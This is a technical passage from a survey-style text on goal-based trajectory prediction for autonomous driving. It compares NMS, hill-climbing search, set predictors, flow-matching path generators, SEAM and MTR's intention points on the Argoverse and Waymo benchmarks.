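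The miss rate is harder to optimise with small steps. With goals starting at 20 and 22 m, the only remaining miss is the endpoint at 40 m. If the second goal moves beyond 26 m, it loses the endpoint at 24 m, and it doesn't cover the one at 40 m until it reaches 38 m. Larger random shifts, or a better starting set, can get past such a gap.

On the Argoverse validation set, 20 ms of search per example gave a miss rate of 7.6%, 100 ms gave 7.0%, and 500 ms gave 6.9%. Even 100 ms is slow for a car that gets new positions ten times a second and must predict several agents. Gu and colleagues therefore run the search offline, during training, and teach a network to produce similar sets quickly.

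This goal set predictor has 12 heads, small output networks that each predict a complete set of goals. With six goals, each head outputs 13 numbers: two coordinates per goal and one confidence for the whole set. The first stage of training uses recorded endpoints to train the rest of the model, including the heatmap. The second stage trains only the set predictor, using pseudo-labels, which are targets that come from the search rather than from people or recordings.

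For each training example, the second stage works like this:

1. Each head proposes six goals, and the heatmap gives the expected error of each set.
2. The search shifts the goals of the best head at random 100 times and keeps the set with the lowest expected error as the pseudo-label.
3. The loss pulls each of that head's goals towards the shifted version of itself, and trains the confidences to pick out this head.

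Each pseudo-label goal started as one of the head's own goals, so it is already matched to a prediction. When the model runs in a car, it outputs the set of goals from the most confident head.

A pseudo-label comes from the heatmap, so it can include both a left and a right turn, which a single recording cannot. Its quality therefore depends on the heatmap. If the heatmap gives a right turn too little probability, the search will leave it out, and the set predictor will learn to leave it out too. Updating only the best head is also a form of winner-takes-all training, but here each head predicts a whole set, and the heatmap determines the best one instead of a single recorded endpoint.

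### A different set for each score

Gu and colleagues tuned each method separately for minFDE and for the miss rate, which for NMS meant choosing the best threshold for each metric. The results below are from the Argoverse validation set.

| Method | Tuned for | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMS | minFDE | 1.26 m | 8.6% |
| NMS | miss rate | 1.28 m | 8.2% |
| Hill climbing | minFDE | 1.05 m | 9.8% |
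| Hill climbing | miss rate | 1.27 m | 7.0% |
| Set predictor | minFDE | 1.05 m | 9.7% |
| Set predictor | miss rate | 1.37 m | 7.0% |

Changing the NMS threshold has little effect, but changing the search objective shifts minFDE by 0.22 m and the miss rate by 2.8 percentage points, improving one and worsening the other. The set predictor matches the search on the metric it was tuned for, although when tuned for miss rate, its minFDE is 0.10 m worse than the search's.

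Hill climbing for minFDE misses more often than NMS does, despite much smaller average errors. The pairs {21, 40} and {22, 40} show how this can happen. Moving the first prediction from 22 to 21 m brings it a metre closer to the endpoints at 20 and 21 m, which have a combined probability of 0.55. The move also increases the distance to the endpoint at 24 m from 2 m to 3 m, which adds little to the average distance but makes that endpoint a miss.

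HOME and DenseTNT show a similar trade-off between miss rate and minFDE. On the Argoverse test set, tuning HOME for minFDE instead of miss rate lowers minFDE by 0.09 m but raises miss rate by 1.1 percentage points. For DenseTNT's search, the changes are 0.21 m and 2.1 points. If one team tuned its model for minFDE and another for miss rate, a difference of a tenth of a metre in minFDE may therefore not reflect any difference in the underlying predictions.

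Benchmarks can also change how they rank entries. In March 2021, the Argoverse leaderboard ranked them by miss rate, and HOME was first. By November, it ranked them by Brier-minFDE, and a combination of HOME and GOHOME was tenth, although its miss rate of 8.5% was the lowest of the six entries that *MultiPath++* lists. Among them, the new leader had a miss rate of 11.4%. Neither metric gives extra weight to an unlikely endpoint that would be dangerous to overlook.

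### What probability each survivor gets

After choosing its predictions, the model must also give each one a probability. The simplest option is to keep the candidates' scores. In the example, NMS would leave 20 m with 0.30 and 40 m with 0.20, which become 0.60 and 0.40 when scaled to add up to 1. But 0.40 is too high, because the car has only a 20% chance of reaching 40 m. The other 0.50 belonged to candidates that NMS deleted or never chose, and scaling adds part of it to the wrong manoeuvre.

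HOME instead gives each trajectory the probability inside the 2 m circle around its endpoint. The pair {22, 40} correctly gets 0.80 and 0.20. The pair {21, 40} gets 0.70 and 0.20, and the missing 0.10 is the chance of ending outside both circles. This works only if the circles don't overlap. The circles for {20, 21} do overlap, and each contains 0.70, so the total is 1.40.

The updates that lower minFDE pull predictions closer together, which may be why they make HOME's probabilities worse. One Argoverse score adds −log p to the endpoint error. Four updates lowered HOME's endpoint error by 0.09 but raised its −log p term from 1.58 to 1.72, so the total rose from 3.03 to 3.08.

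Scheerer and colleagues use the sum over each rectangle as its confidence. Each rectangle is twice as long and wide as Waymo's hit window, so the confidence includes some endpoints that would count as misses. DenseTNT's set predictor gives only one confidence for each set of goals, so the probabilities of individual goals must come from another source, such as the heatmap.

*MultiPath++* reassigns all of the probability. It trains several output heads, pools their trajectories, and chooses starting centres with a greedy coverage rule like HOME's, applied to whole trajectories. It then repeats two steps: it shares out each pooled trajectory's probability among the centres according to how well each centre explains it, and it moves each centre to the weighted average of its share. The final probability of centre h is

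$$\bar q_h = \sum_i q_i\, p(h \mid \mu_i),$$

where q is the probability of pooled trajectory μ, and p(h | μ) is the share that goes to centre h. These probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the group from 20 to 24 m would get 0.80 and a centre at about 21.2 m.

Brier-minFDE penalizes low probability on the prediction nearest the car's actual endpoint. If the car ends at 21 m, raising that prediction's probability from 0.30 to 0.80 cuts the penalty from 0.49 to 0.04.

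### When the model outputs 64 trajectories

Many recent models skip the heatmap and output 64 whole trajectories, but they still have to reduce them to five or six. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* that winner-takes-all training makes the trajectories' confidences a poor guide for choosing among them, because trajectories that cover the same manoeuvre split its probability. If ten trajectories split the 0.80 in the example equally, each would have 0.08, and the unlikely endpoint at 40 m would rank first.

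They tested ways of going from 64 trajectories to five. These are their results on Waymo's data for MTR-e2e, a variant of the model by Shi and colleagues:

| Method | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 6.34 m | 63.4% |
| NMS | 5.86 m | 59.1% |
| Merging | 3.55 m | 60.2% |
| Training the model to output only five | 3.39 m | 55.6% |

Merging uses k-means to group the trajectories by endpoint, then outputs the probability-weighted average of each group. It cuts minFDE by 39% compared with NMS but misses slightly more often. The other two models tested on Waymo's data show the same pattern. An average can fall between two manoeuvres, fairly close to both but outside the hit window of either, which would explain why minFDE improves but the miss rate doesn't.

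The comparison probably understates how well NMS can perform. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.2 m, which allows many near-duplicates in an 8-second forecast. Han and colleagues used 2.5 m in LAMP, following the original model. The errors in the comparison are also far larger than the 1.22 m that the full version of the original model achieved on Waymo's test set with six trajectories. The settings differ, but a gap this wide makes it unclear whether the ranking would hold for a better-tuned model.

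Wu and colleagues also correct the confidences without moving any trajectories. They replace the all-or-nothing training label with a share for every trajectory that could explain the recording:

$$w_k = \frac{\hat p_k\, p(y \mid \hat y_k)}{\sum_z \hat p_z\, p(y \mid \hat y_z)},$$

where y is the recorded trajectory, and the model's own confidence and spread around each prediction determine the shares. They then train a small extra network to match these labels. Suppose the car in the example ended at 21 m and each prediction has a standard deviation of 1 m. The candidate at 21 m gets a share of 0.48 instead of 1, while 20 m gets 0.35 and 22 m gets 0.17.

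With NMS, this lowered MTR-e2e's minFDE from 4.44 to 3.75 m on nuScenes, but only from 5.86 to 5.48 m on Waymo's data, where the miss rate rose from 59.1% to 60.3%. They advise training a model to output the required number of trajectories if that number is fixed. Merging is suitable when the number may change, and the corrected confidences when speed matters most.

### Learning to rank and to avoid duplicates

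Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajFlow*, keep NMS but bring it into training. Their model removes near-duplicates first and then finds the trajectory closest to the recording, so training follows the same selection procedure as actual use. They also add a loss that teaches the model to put all its trajectories in order of accuracy. If σ lists the trajectories from most to least accurate and r is a learned score, the loss is −log of

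$$p(\sigma) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\exp r_{\sigma(k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}\exp r_{\sigma(j)}}.$$

This is the probability of drawing the trajectories in the right order, one at a time, with a softmax over those that remain. Unlike a label that marks only one winner, it distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. But near copies of a good trajectory also rank highly, so this ranking can't remove duplicates. Yan and colleagues got worse results when they applied this loss to the confidences themselves, so they used it to train a separate set of scores and kept the ordinary confidences for NMS.

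Other models prune candidates before generating trajectories. *BEVTraj* does this with queries to avoid generating a trajectory for every candidate. In LAMP, NMS still reduces the selector's 16 candidates to six. When Han and colleagues let the selector choose the final six by itself, minFDE on Argoverse 2 rose from 1.785 to 2.302 m. The increase is unsurprising because the selector's training target does not account for how often drivers choose each endpoint.

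In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to do without NMS, which they say needs careful tuning and may not work with the same settings across scenes. Their model, ModeSeq, produces its six trajectories in order, and each one can use those before it. A faster version produces all six at once, but each trajectory still attends only to those earlier in the order.

Access to the earlier trajectories doesn't by itself keep the model from copying them, so the training rule discourages copies. Among the trajectories close enough to the recording to count as a match, only the earliest gets a positive label, even if a later one is closer. If none matches, the closest one gets it, as in winner-takes-all training. Suppose that the first two outputs are at 20 and 21 m and a match means within 2 m. The first output gets the positive label for every recording that ends at 20, 21 or 22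 m. The second gets it only for those that end at 24 or 40 m. Recordings that end at 40 m are twice as common as those that end at 24 m, so they pull the second output towards 40 m. A further loss penalises the model unless the matching trajectory's confidence is at least 0.1 higher than those of trajectories that don't match.

On Waymo's validation set, ModeSeq had a soft mAP of 0.456 and a miss rate of 12.1%. QCNet, which has the same encoder but outputs its trajectories independently, had 0.451 and 12.5%. ModeSeq's minFDE was slightly worse, at 1.07 m against 1.02 m. *ModeSeq* (2024), the first version of this work, also reported slightly lower accuracy but better coverage and ranking.

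NMS remains competitive, however. On Waymo's test set, with neither model using lidar or being combined with others, TrajFlow had a soft mAP of 0.471 and a miss rate of 11.6%, compared with 0.449 and 12.4% for ModeSeq. ModeSeq had the lower minFDE, at 1.08 m compared with 1.17 m. The models differ in much more than how they avoid duplicates, so these scores don't show which selection method is better.

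## Generating the path to each destination

After a model chooses its goals, it fills in the positions leading to each one, a step called trajectory completion. On Waymo's benchmark, these are 15 of the 16 positions in every trajectory. This step determines the shape of the path and the speed along it. Ideally, a real vehicle could follow the resulting trajectory.

The simplest path generator is TNT's two-layer network, whose loss doesn't link one position to the next. At ten positions per second, shifting a single position forward by 10 cm changes the implied acceleration there by 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The same shift changes the average error over 30 positions by at most about 3 mm, so it barely affects minADE.

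Many later networks, like the one Zhao and colleagues trained, get better goals in training than in use. Y-net, the pedestrian model in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*, trains on true endpoints and intermediate points but runs on sampled ones. The planner in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) trains on the end of the recorded path, but in use it takes the end of a template path chosen by a scoring model. In *EPN*, Peng, Chu and colleagues (2024) instead train the path network on endpoints generated by their own model. This narrows the gap between training and use but doesn't close it, because their endpoint generator, a CVAE, is given the true endpoint during training.

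### Same endpoint, different timing

TNT draws only one path to each goal, and over 8 seconds that can go badly wrong. Suppose a car is standing at a stop line, and the lane it has to cross lies between 6 and 10 m ahead. It may pull out at once, accelerating at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds and then slowing at 1 m/s² until it stops behind a queue. Or it may wait 4 seconds and then accelerate at 3 m/s². Either way, it is 24 m past the line after 8 seconds:

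| Time | Goes at once | Waits | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 6 m | 0 m | 3 m |
| 4 s | 16 m | 0 m | 8 m |
| 6 s | 22 m | 6 m | 14 m |
| 8 s | 24 m | 24 m | 24 m |

If we treat the other car as a point, it is in the crossing lane from 2.0 to 2.7 seconds if it goes immediately, and from 6.0 to 6.6 seconds if it waits. If the self-driving car plans to reach the junction along that lane at 2.5 seconds, only the first path leads to a collision.

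If both futures are equally likely, a network trained with squared error outputs their average. On this average path, the car is in the lane from 3.1 to 4.8 seconds, when it would not be there in either future, and the lane is clear at 2.5 seconds. The endpoint is right, so the path would count as a hit under an endpoint-only miss rate like Argoverse's, even though it is off by 5 m on average along the way. Waymo's scores would reflect the error because they also include the positions at 3 and 5 seconds, where the average path is off by 5.75 m and 9 m.

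Adding the final speed to the goal would separate these two futures, since one car has stopped and the other is moving at 12 m/s. It wouldn't help if the car that waits also brakes for the queue and stops at the same point.

This matters more if scenes often leave it unclear which vehicle will go first. If a lorry is already entering the junction, the context encoder has enough information to predict that the car will wait, so one path is enough. TNT's test of ten paths per goal could not have revealed the problem, because the two futures are 11.5 m apart at its 3-second horizon and therefore have different goals.

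### Waypoints and several paths per goal

One solution is to predict where the car will be partway through. Gu and colleagues used intermediate goals at 3 and 5 seconds. These would separate the two futures, since after 3 seconds the car has either driven 11.5 m or not moved.

Y-net, which predicts pedestrians' paths, samples a goal from a heatmap, then a waypoint (a position partway through the forecast), and then predicts a heatmap for each remaining moment. The waypoint heatmap covers the routes to every goal, so Y-net multiplies it by a Gaussian bump centred on the straight line to the chosen goal. For a waypoint halfway through the forecast, the bump is halfway along the line. Its spread across the line is a sixth of the distance to the goal, and its spread along the line is half that. In 30-second forecasts on the Stanford Drone Dataset, matching the waypoint to the goal cut the average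 error from 65.0 to 52.3 pixels.

Y-net can also sample several waypoints for each goal, which gives several paths to it. With 20 better-chosen goals, going from one path per goal to five lowered the average error from 47.9 to 39.5 pixels. On a second dataset, of pedestrians at road intersections, the average error fell from 15.0 to 12.7 pixels. These are reductions of 18% and 15%, compared with about 3% in TNT's test at 3 seconds. Y-net's final error didn't change, since the goals were the same. Some of the gain comes from scoring the best of 100 paths instead of the best of 20, but the result suggests that one path per goal becomes a worse approximation at long horizons.

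Y-net's Gaussian would work badly for the car at the stop line, though. It is centred on steady progress, so for a goal 24 m away, the centre after 4 seconds is about 12 m along the line. If the spread along the line is treated as a standard deviation, it is 2 m. A car that goes at once is then two standard deviations from the centre, and one that waits is six. The Gaussian's density is about nine million times higher for the first, so Y-net would almost never sample the waiting path. Its paths to one goal probably vary more in route than in timing.

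Scoring whole trajectories, as TNT does, helps only if the model has generated both paths. If it has, TNT's duplicate check would keep both, because they are 18 m apart at 5 seconds. NMS on the endpoints alone would delete one.

### Paths that a vehicle could drive

Another approach is to predict how the driver uses the pedals and steering wheel, and calculate the positions from that. The decoder introduced in *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) predicts an acceleration and a steering angle at each step, clips both to an allowed range, and uses a simple model of a two-axle vehicle to calculate the next position, heading and speed. *Imagining The Road Ahead* (2021) reports that one such model, the bicycle model, describes the vehicle paths in the INTERACTION dataset almost perfectly.

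Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, extended the idea to pedestrians and cyclists. They limit vehicles to accelerations of 8 m/s² in either direction and a turning radius of at least about 3.3 m. For pedestrians, they predict acceleration along each axis, which allows turning on the spot. By these limits, 27% of the recorded trajectories in Argoverse 2's validation set are physically impossible. Recorded vehicle accelerations reach 202 m/s², which can only be tracking noise. HPTR, the model they started from, broke the limits in 88% of its predictions, and adding the kinematic layer reduced this to zero.

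The layer makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Adding it alone raised minFDE from 1.49 to 1.80 m after equal training. The final model reached 1.51 m, but it had other improvements and trained for twice as long as the 1.49 m baseline. Part of the lost accuracy may not matter on the road, because a model limited to physically possible motion can't reproduce recorded trajectories that are physically impossible. Even when Baden and colleagues chose the controls to follow the recorded trajectories as closely as possible, the endpoints were off by 0.57 m on average.

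These limits are also generous, since an acceleration of 8 m/s² takes a car from rest to 100 km/h in 3.5 seconds. At the stop line, they don't rule out the average of the two real paths, which is drivable but which neither driver would take. All three paths stay within 3 m/s².

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ControlMTR*, use the controls only as guidance. Their model predicts each path twice, once directly as positions and once as a series of accelerations a and heading rates ω. It converts the controls to positions step by step:

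$$v_t = v_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t\,\Delta t,$$
$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t,$$

where v is speed, θ is heading, and the model clips a and ω to fixed limits first. One loss pulls the control-based path towards the recording. Another, with a weight of 0.1, penalises the distance between the two predicted paths. The model outputs the direct path, so it can still break the limits, but training pushes it towards paths that obey them.

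On Waymo's data, adding this guidance raised soft mAP from 0.4225 to 0.4307 and lowered the miss rate from 13.50% to 13.38%. In an experiment with a fifth of the training data, a guidance weight of 0.1 raised soft mAP from 0.362 to 0.368, but a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 0.344. The full model also reduced the share of its 64 trajectories that cross a road edge or a solid double line from 66% to 39%. But ControlMTR also places its typical endpoints along permitted lanes, and Sun and colleagues don't report how much of the reduction comes from the controls.

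### Correcting the endpoint

TNT fixes the endpoint before it generates the path, so it can't use the path to improve the endpoint. ControlMTR, like the MTR model it builds on, refines both over six decoder layers. Each layer predicts a path for each mode. The next layer takes the end of that path as the new endpoint, gathers map features from around the path, and predicts the path again. If a first path towards a distant goal falls short, the next layer can use map features from the part of the road where the car is now likely to end up.

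EPN corrects its predicted endpoint once, before generating any path. It feeds the endpoint into a small network, which outputs an offset that EPN adds to the endpoint. On recordings of US motorways, this correction lowered the endpoint error at 5 seconds from 1.67 to 1.58 m and made almost no difference over the first 2 seconds.

Repeated refinement takes time. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*, measured 118 ms per forecast for QCNet, which draws its paths in segments and then refines them. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.6 m in that time. Adding SmartRefine's further refinement steps to QCNet improves Brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2 from 1.91 to 1.86 but takes even longer.

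### Generating paths from noise

Diffusion and flow-matching models can generate many different paths to the same goal, without a separate waypoint, by turning random noise into trajectories. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise, usually in many small steps. Flow matching learns a more direct transformation from noise to trajectory, which tends to need fewer steps.

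To train a flow-matching model, take a recorded trajectory x₁ and random noise x₀ of the same size, and mix them in proportion t, a number between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, t, g, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2 .$$

The network u takes the mixture, the goal g and the scene c as input, and learns to predict the vector from the noise to the recorded trajectory. If the trajectory were a single number, with noise −1 and recorded value 3, the mixture at t = 0.25 would be 0 and the correct output would be 4. To generate a trajectory, the model starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction, updating the prediction at each step. At the stop line, some noise samples should lead to a path where the car goes immediately, and others to a path where it waits.

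*GoalFlow* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to plan the self-driving car's own path. The model scores 4,096 or 8,192 typical endpoints on how close each is likely to be to the human driver's endpoint and whether the car would fit within the drivable area there. The flow-matching network then generates several trajectories toward the best endpoint, and the model picks one that ends near it and makes good progress. Generating trajectories in a single step instead of the best number of steps lowered the model's driving score by only 1.6%.

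Taking only one step is fast, but it averages the possible trajectories. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and carries no information about the trajectory, so the best prediction under squared error is the average trajectory minus the noise. One full step from there gives exactly the average. A single-step model would therefore put the car from the stop line in the middle of the junction, just as a regressor would. GoalFlow's small drop in score may mean that little variation remained once the goal was fixed. But the score covers only the one trajectory GoalFlow selects, so we can't tell from it whether the model has lost the alternatives.

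The network can also generate controls instead of positions. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies flow matching to sequences of acceleration and curvature, again for the car's own driving.

### SpecFlow

*SpecFlow*, from November 2026, describes a flow-matching forecaster that generates accelerations. It represents them as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and keeps only the slower half, so a pedestrian's next 12 positions take 12 numbers instead of 24. Starting from the last observed speed, it adds up the accelerations to get velocities, then adds up the velocities to get positions. The resulting paths are smooth, but unlike a kinematic decoder, the method doesn't cap the acceleration.

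For each person in the scene, the model passes only the most confident of 20 candidate endpoints to the generator, which then produces 20 joint forecasts for everyone. All 20 forecasts are therefore based on the same endpoint for each person. If that endpoint corresponds to a left turn but the person turns right, any correct forecast has to come from the noise and from what distinguishes the 20 outputs inside the network.

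On the pedestrian scenes of ETH/UCY, the best of SpecFlow's 20 forecasts had an average error of 0.15 m and a final error of 0.22 m, compared with 0.19 m and 0.30 m for the next best results. On basketball players' movements over 4 seconds, SpecFlow had the lowest average error, 0.69 m, and tied for the lowest final error, 0.86 m. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, it ranked fourth, with a final error of 11.57 pixels compared with the best result of 10.65. SpecFlow doesn't use a map or an image of the scene, which probably increases its error on that dataset.

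Two variants show what the endpoint contributes. One trained without an endpoint, and the other received the true one. These are the final errors for the best of 20 forecasts:

| Endpoint given to the generator | ETH/UCY | Basketball | Stanford Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 m | 0.895 m | 12.39 px |
| Most confident prediction | 0.22 m | 0.869 m | 11.57 px |
| True endpoint | 0.18 m | 0.811 m | 10.54 px |

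In SpecFlow, the predicted endpoint gives 30% to 50% of the improvement that the true endpoint would. SpecFlow uses the endpoint as a hint rather than a constraint, so even with the true endpoint, its best forecast on ETH/UCY ends 0.18 m away from it, whereas TNT's paths end almost exactly at their goals. How SpecFlow represents motion matters at least as much as the endpoint, since generating positions frame by frame instead of acceleration waves raised the ETH/UCY error to 0.28 m. The main results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences, especially on basketball, could be partly chance.

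The method's speed looks manageable, since cutting the number of steps from 100 to 20 reduced the time per basketball scene from 17.6 to 3.7 ms and left the main errors unchanged to two decimals. It is still unclear whether the method works for traffic, because none of the three tests involved forecasting cars or using lanes.

### Reusing the last forecast's endpoints

A self-driving car makes a new forecast every fraction of a second, so it already has the previous one available, though benchmarks treat each forecast as a separate problem. SEAM, a March 2026 model by Prutsch and colleagues, uses the endpoints of the previous forecast to select which parts of the scene to focus on.

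For each endpoint in the previous forecast, SEAM collects the lanes and agents within 30 m and encodes them in coordinates centred on that endpoint. It also encodes the scene around the agent's current position in the usual way. Each learned query, one per output trajectory, then combines the features around the agent with those around one of the old endpoints. For example, if the last forecast had a car turning right, the new one can account for a pedestrian who has just reached the crossing around the corner. The new path doesn't have to end at the old endpoint. SEAM gets much of the benefit of refinement, which also uses the road near a first prediction, but needs only one pass.

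On Argoverse 2's validation set, Prutsch and colleagues compared this with two earlier ways of passing on information, which reuse the previous scene features and the previous trajectories:

| What the model carries over | minFDE | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 m | 2.00 |
| Scene features and trajectories | 1.29 m | 1.93 |
| Regions around the old endpoints | 1.27 m | 1.88 |
| All of these | 1.25 m | 1.85 |

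The endpoint regions help slightly more than the other two mechanisms combined. A small region provides most of the benefit, since a 10 m radius gave a minFDE of 1.27 m, compared with 1.25 m for a 30 m radius.

On the test set, SEAM and DeMo, another streaming model, tied for the best Brier-minFDE (1.84) among the published single models that Prutsch and colleagues list. DeMo's trajectories were closer to the truth, with a minFDE of 1.17 m against SEAM's 1.24 m and a miss rate of 13% against 15%. SEAM still tied because Brier-minFDE also scores the probabilities assigned to trajectories, and SEAM's were better.

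Its main advantage is speed when there are many forecasts to make. These are the times for one update on an Nvidia V100 processor:

| Model | 1 forecast | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMotion | 24 ms | 88 ms | 150 ms |
| SEAM | 28 ms | 50 ms | 74 ms |
| DeMo | 39 ms | 83 ms | 142 ms |
| QCNet | 118 ms | 680 ms | – |

RealMotion is slightly faster than SEAM for a single forecast, but a car in town usually has to predict the motion of many agents at once. SEAM took 38 ms per scene on average with an extra module that makes the agents' forecasts consistent.

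The accuracy tests used forecasts made one second apart, at 3, 4 and 5 seconds into each recording. A car that updates its forecasts ten times a second would have more recent endpoints to work from, which should help. But an agent that has just come into view, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, has no previous forecast, so SEAM has to predict its first path without those endpoints.

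## Learned intention points in place of dense candidates

TNT and DenseTNT need dense candidates because their paths end at or very near the chosen goal. The Motion Transformer (MTR), which Shi and colleagues published in 2022, also assigns each path a point on the ground, but the path can end many metres from it. MTR therefore needs only 64 points for an 8-second forecast, whereas a one-metre grid would need tens of thousands.

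### How the model works

Shi and colleagues take the endpoints of the training trajectories, measured relative to each agent's starting position and heading, and group them into 64 clusters with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes an intention point. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own 64 points, although one network handles all three. Shi and colleagues note that the vehicle points include a row straight ahead, which covers the same direction at different speeds. An intention point therefore represents both direction and speed, rather than a manoeuvre such as "go straight".

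The points are the same in every scene. MTR turns each one into a vector called a static query:

$$Q_k = \text{MLP}(\text{PE}(I_k)),$$

where I is the point's coordinates, PE converts them into sines and cosines of several frequencies, and MLP is a small learned network. Each static query is responsible for one mode and doesn't change during a forecast. It has a partner, the dynamic query, which starts at the same point but then moves with the end of the predicted path.

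A forecast works like this:

1. The encoder processes the agents' tracks and the 768 map polylines nearest to the agent, with each one attending only to its 16 nearest neighbours.
2. A small network predicts one future for every agent in the scene and adds it to that agent's features. These rough forecasts miss a vehicle's position after 8 seconds by 3.5 m on average, and a cyclist's by 6.4 m.
3. The 64 queries exchange information through attention, with the static queries marking which mode is which.
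4. Each query gathers features from the agents and from the 128 polylines closest to its latest path. There is no path yet in the first round, so MTR uses the polylines closest to the intention point.
5. The network predicts a new path and confidence for each query, and the end of the path becomes the new dynamic query.

Steps 3 to 5 make up one decoder layer, and MTR has six. The output is a Gaussian mixture, which gives the probability density of the agent being at position o at time t:

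$$P_t(o) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} p_k\, \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_{k,t}, \Sigma_{k,t}).$$

Here p is the confidence of query k, and 𝒩 is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Each query's means at successive times form one predicted path. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) with a 2.5 m threshold reduces the 64 paths to six.

### Which query learns from each recording

MTR still uses a form of winner-takes-all training, because each recording corrects the path of only one query. But it picks the winner differently. The responsible query is the one whose intention point lies closest to the true endpoint, whatever the network currently predicts. If this is query h and y is the recorded position, the loss at one moment is

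$$L = -\log p_h - \log \mathcal{N}(y;\, \mu_h, \Sigma_h).$$

The first term raises the confidence of query h and so lowers the others. The second moves the predicted path towards the recorded one and adjusts its spread. Ignoring a constant, the second term is 4.5 for an error of 3 m if the standard deviation is 1 m, but only 2.5 if it is 2 m, so a wider distribution gives a lower loss where errors are large. MTR applies this loss after every decoder layer.

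If two intention points lie 20 m and 30 m ahead and a recorded car ends 27 m ahead, the 30 m query is responsible for this recording throughout training, because its point is closer to where the car ends. If training instead picked the query with the closest current prediction, a small update could change the choice. For example, if the 20 m query's path ended at 26 m and the 30 m query's at 28.5 m, the 20 m query would be chosen, with an error of 1 m against 1.5 m. If an update then moved these endpoints to 25.4 m and 28.2 m, the 30 m query would be chosen, with an error of 1.2 m against 1.6 m. Neither endpoint would have moved by more than 0.6 m, yet the correct label for both confidences would have flipped. With 64 queries, many paths lie this close together, so the confidences would have to follow labels that keep changing.

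Wu and colleagues show that picking the closest prediction works much like k-means, because the best path for each output is the average of the recorded paths it is closest to. Shi and colleagues instead do this clustering once, before training, and keep the clusters fixed.

This also gives the confidences a clear meaning. Each query covers the ground closer to its point than to any other. The first term in the loss is the cross-entropy from TNT's goal stage, so p should approach the probability that the agent ends in that area. The path should end near the average of the endpoints there.

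However, the rule can penalise a good forecast. Suppose the 20 m query's path now ends at 26.8 m and the 30 m query's at 33 m. The first path is almost exactly right for the car that stops at 27 m, but training lowers its confidence and corrects the second instead.

The rule also doesn't account for timing. In the earlier example, the car at the stop line ended 24 m ahead whether it went at once or waited. The rule would assign both futures to the same query, which would learn to predict something like their average.

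### What each part contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the parts of the model by training on 20% of Waymo's training scenes, about 97,000, and evaluating on the validation set:

| Model | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six learned queries without points | 1.48 m | 21.3% | 0.263 |
| 64 queries with intention points | 1.47 m | 18.5% | 0.306 |
| + six decoder layers | 1.42 m | 17.8% | 0.317 |
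| + map features from along the path | 1.41 m | 17.6% | 0.323 |
| + predicted futures of other agents | 1.37 m | 16.7% | 0.344 |

The first change brings the largest gain in mAP, 0.043, which Shi and colleagues credit to giving each mode its own query. But it also raises the number of queries from 6 to 64, adds NMS, and presumably changes the training rule, since queries without points can't be matched by point. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of these changes. minADE worsened slightly, from 0.68 m to 0.70 m.

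The measured gain from each later step depends on the order in which the steps are added. Gathering map features along the path raises mAP by 0.006 if the model doesn't yet have the other agents' futures, and by 0.015 if it does.

A cleaner test changes only the positions of the points. With the 64 points on an 8 × 8 grid instead of at the k-means centres, mAP fell from 0.344 to 0.318, and the miss rate rose from 16.7% to 19.7%. Their placement therefore matters about as much as the other agents' futures. A grid puts many points where agents rarely end up, such as far to the side of a fast car.

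The number of layers matters less. Three layers gave an mAP of 0.336, and both six and nine gave 0.344.

### From 6 queries to 100

To separate the effect of the training rule from that of the number of queries, Shi and colleagues trained models with 6, 16, 32, 64 and 100 queries under both rules. Choosing the query by its fixed point gave a better mAP throughout. It also gave a much lower miss rate with many queries, but the miss rate rose sharply with few. Six points can't cover all the places a vehicle might reach in 8 seconds, so each query has to represent a huge area with one path. Choosing the closest prediction did badly with many queries but worked well with few, because any query could predict a path to any place. The six-query variant of MTR therefore uses the closest-prediction rule.

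Shi and colleagues explain the second result by saying that many queries are hard to train when the responsible query keeps switching. In *EDA*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the two rules on the same network with 64 queries, looking at all 64 paths before NMS. The closest-prediction rule had the lower minimum error and miss rate. However, its paths cluster around the most likely places and have similar confidences, so NMS has little basis for picking six. The many-query model therefore produces good paths, but its confidences don't identify them. TNT had a similar problem, with a good trajectory usually among its 50 but often not among its final six.

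### Is it still goal-based?

Shi and colleagues use "goal-based" only for other models, and describe MTR as taking "the best of both types of methods", meaning goal-based prediction and direct regression. There is a good case for not classifying MTR as goal-based. TNT scores its goals before it generates any paths, and each path ends at its goal. MTR produces all 64 paths together with their confidences, and a path can end far from its intention point. MTR also never scores a dense set of candidate locations, which takes much of the computation in the older models.

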